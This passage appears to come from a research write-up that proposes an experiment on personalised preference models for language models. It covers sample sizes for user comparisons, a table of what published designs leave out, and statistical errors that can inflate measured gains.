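Better predictions may not produce better behaviour, so the experiment should end by measuring satisfaction, with each person comparing outputs from the personalised and pooled policies without knowing which is which. If people's true preference rates vary by about 15 points, ten comparisons from each of 400 people can distinguish a 53% preference for the personalised policy from indifference. In a group of 40, the rate would have to be about 59%. The users themselves must judge, because in the study by Zhang and colleagues,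 language models were far more likely than people to rate personalised responses as better.

Personalisation can also damage abilities that everyone wants. After Dong and colleagues tuned a reward model to individual users, its accuracy on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. The experiment should therefore include some questions that have the same right answer for everyone.

### Where published designs stop

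Researchers have already tried most parts of this protocol, but separately.

| Design | Parts it uses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chhan and colleagues | Simulated crowds with varied noise, and a minority to detect | Real people, and a second group ratio |
| Kalra and colleagues | Training with and without IDs, new users, and tests of the policy | Real people, and a check on how much the crowd's labels contribute |
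| Dong and colleagues | Accuracy per person, a minority user, new users, and separate rewards | Repeats, and shuffled identities |
| Romanova and colleagues | Swapped histories, a model trained without histories, and new users | Preferences, since the task has correct answers |
| Higashi | Tests on new people, and a simulated check of statistical power | A model with distinct groups, and any trained behaviour |
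| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Repeats after three days | Enough repeats, with only 75 from 10 people |
| Ma and colleagues | A check that reward accuracy predicts the policy's quality | More than one question per user |

The most serious gap is that none of the designs both compares people and repeats questions. Without repeats, a small gain from personalisation could mean that the method is weak or that it is already close to the best achievable result. These explanations call for opposite decisions about whether to keep working on the method.

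### Errors that would mislead

Removing the pairs on which people agree inflates the gain, as it did for the simulated users who disagreed only about cats and dogs. Accuracy on disputed pairs should therefore appear alongside overall accuracy.

Testing on people seen in training means a model can recognise them instead of learning from their answers. When Romanova and colleagues tested users from the training data, the model did 3.2 points better with a user's own history than with a similar user's. For new users, the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

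*Choosing the number of groups on the test data* makes the chosen setting look better than it is, because luck affects which setting scores highest. Suppose five settings are equally good and the test group has 40 people. With independent errors and the variation assumed in the sample-size calculation, the highest-scoring setting would appear about 2 points better than it is. Kalra and colleagues set the number of components in their model through ablation studies, which compare results at several settings. Such comparisons need people who play no part in the final test. Chhan and colleagues avoided the problem by using the Bayesian information criterion, which scores how closely a model fits the data and subtracts a penalty for every extra parameter.

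Counting a person's own vote in the majority makes people look more alike than they are. If five people choose at random between two options, each of them matches the majority of the five 69% of the time. Each would match the majority of a separate group 50% of the time.
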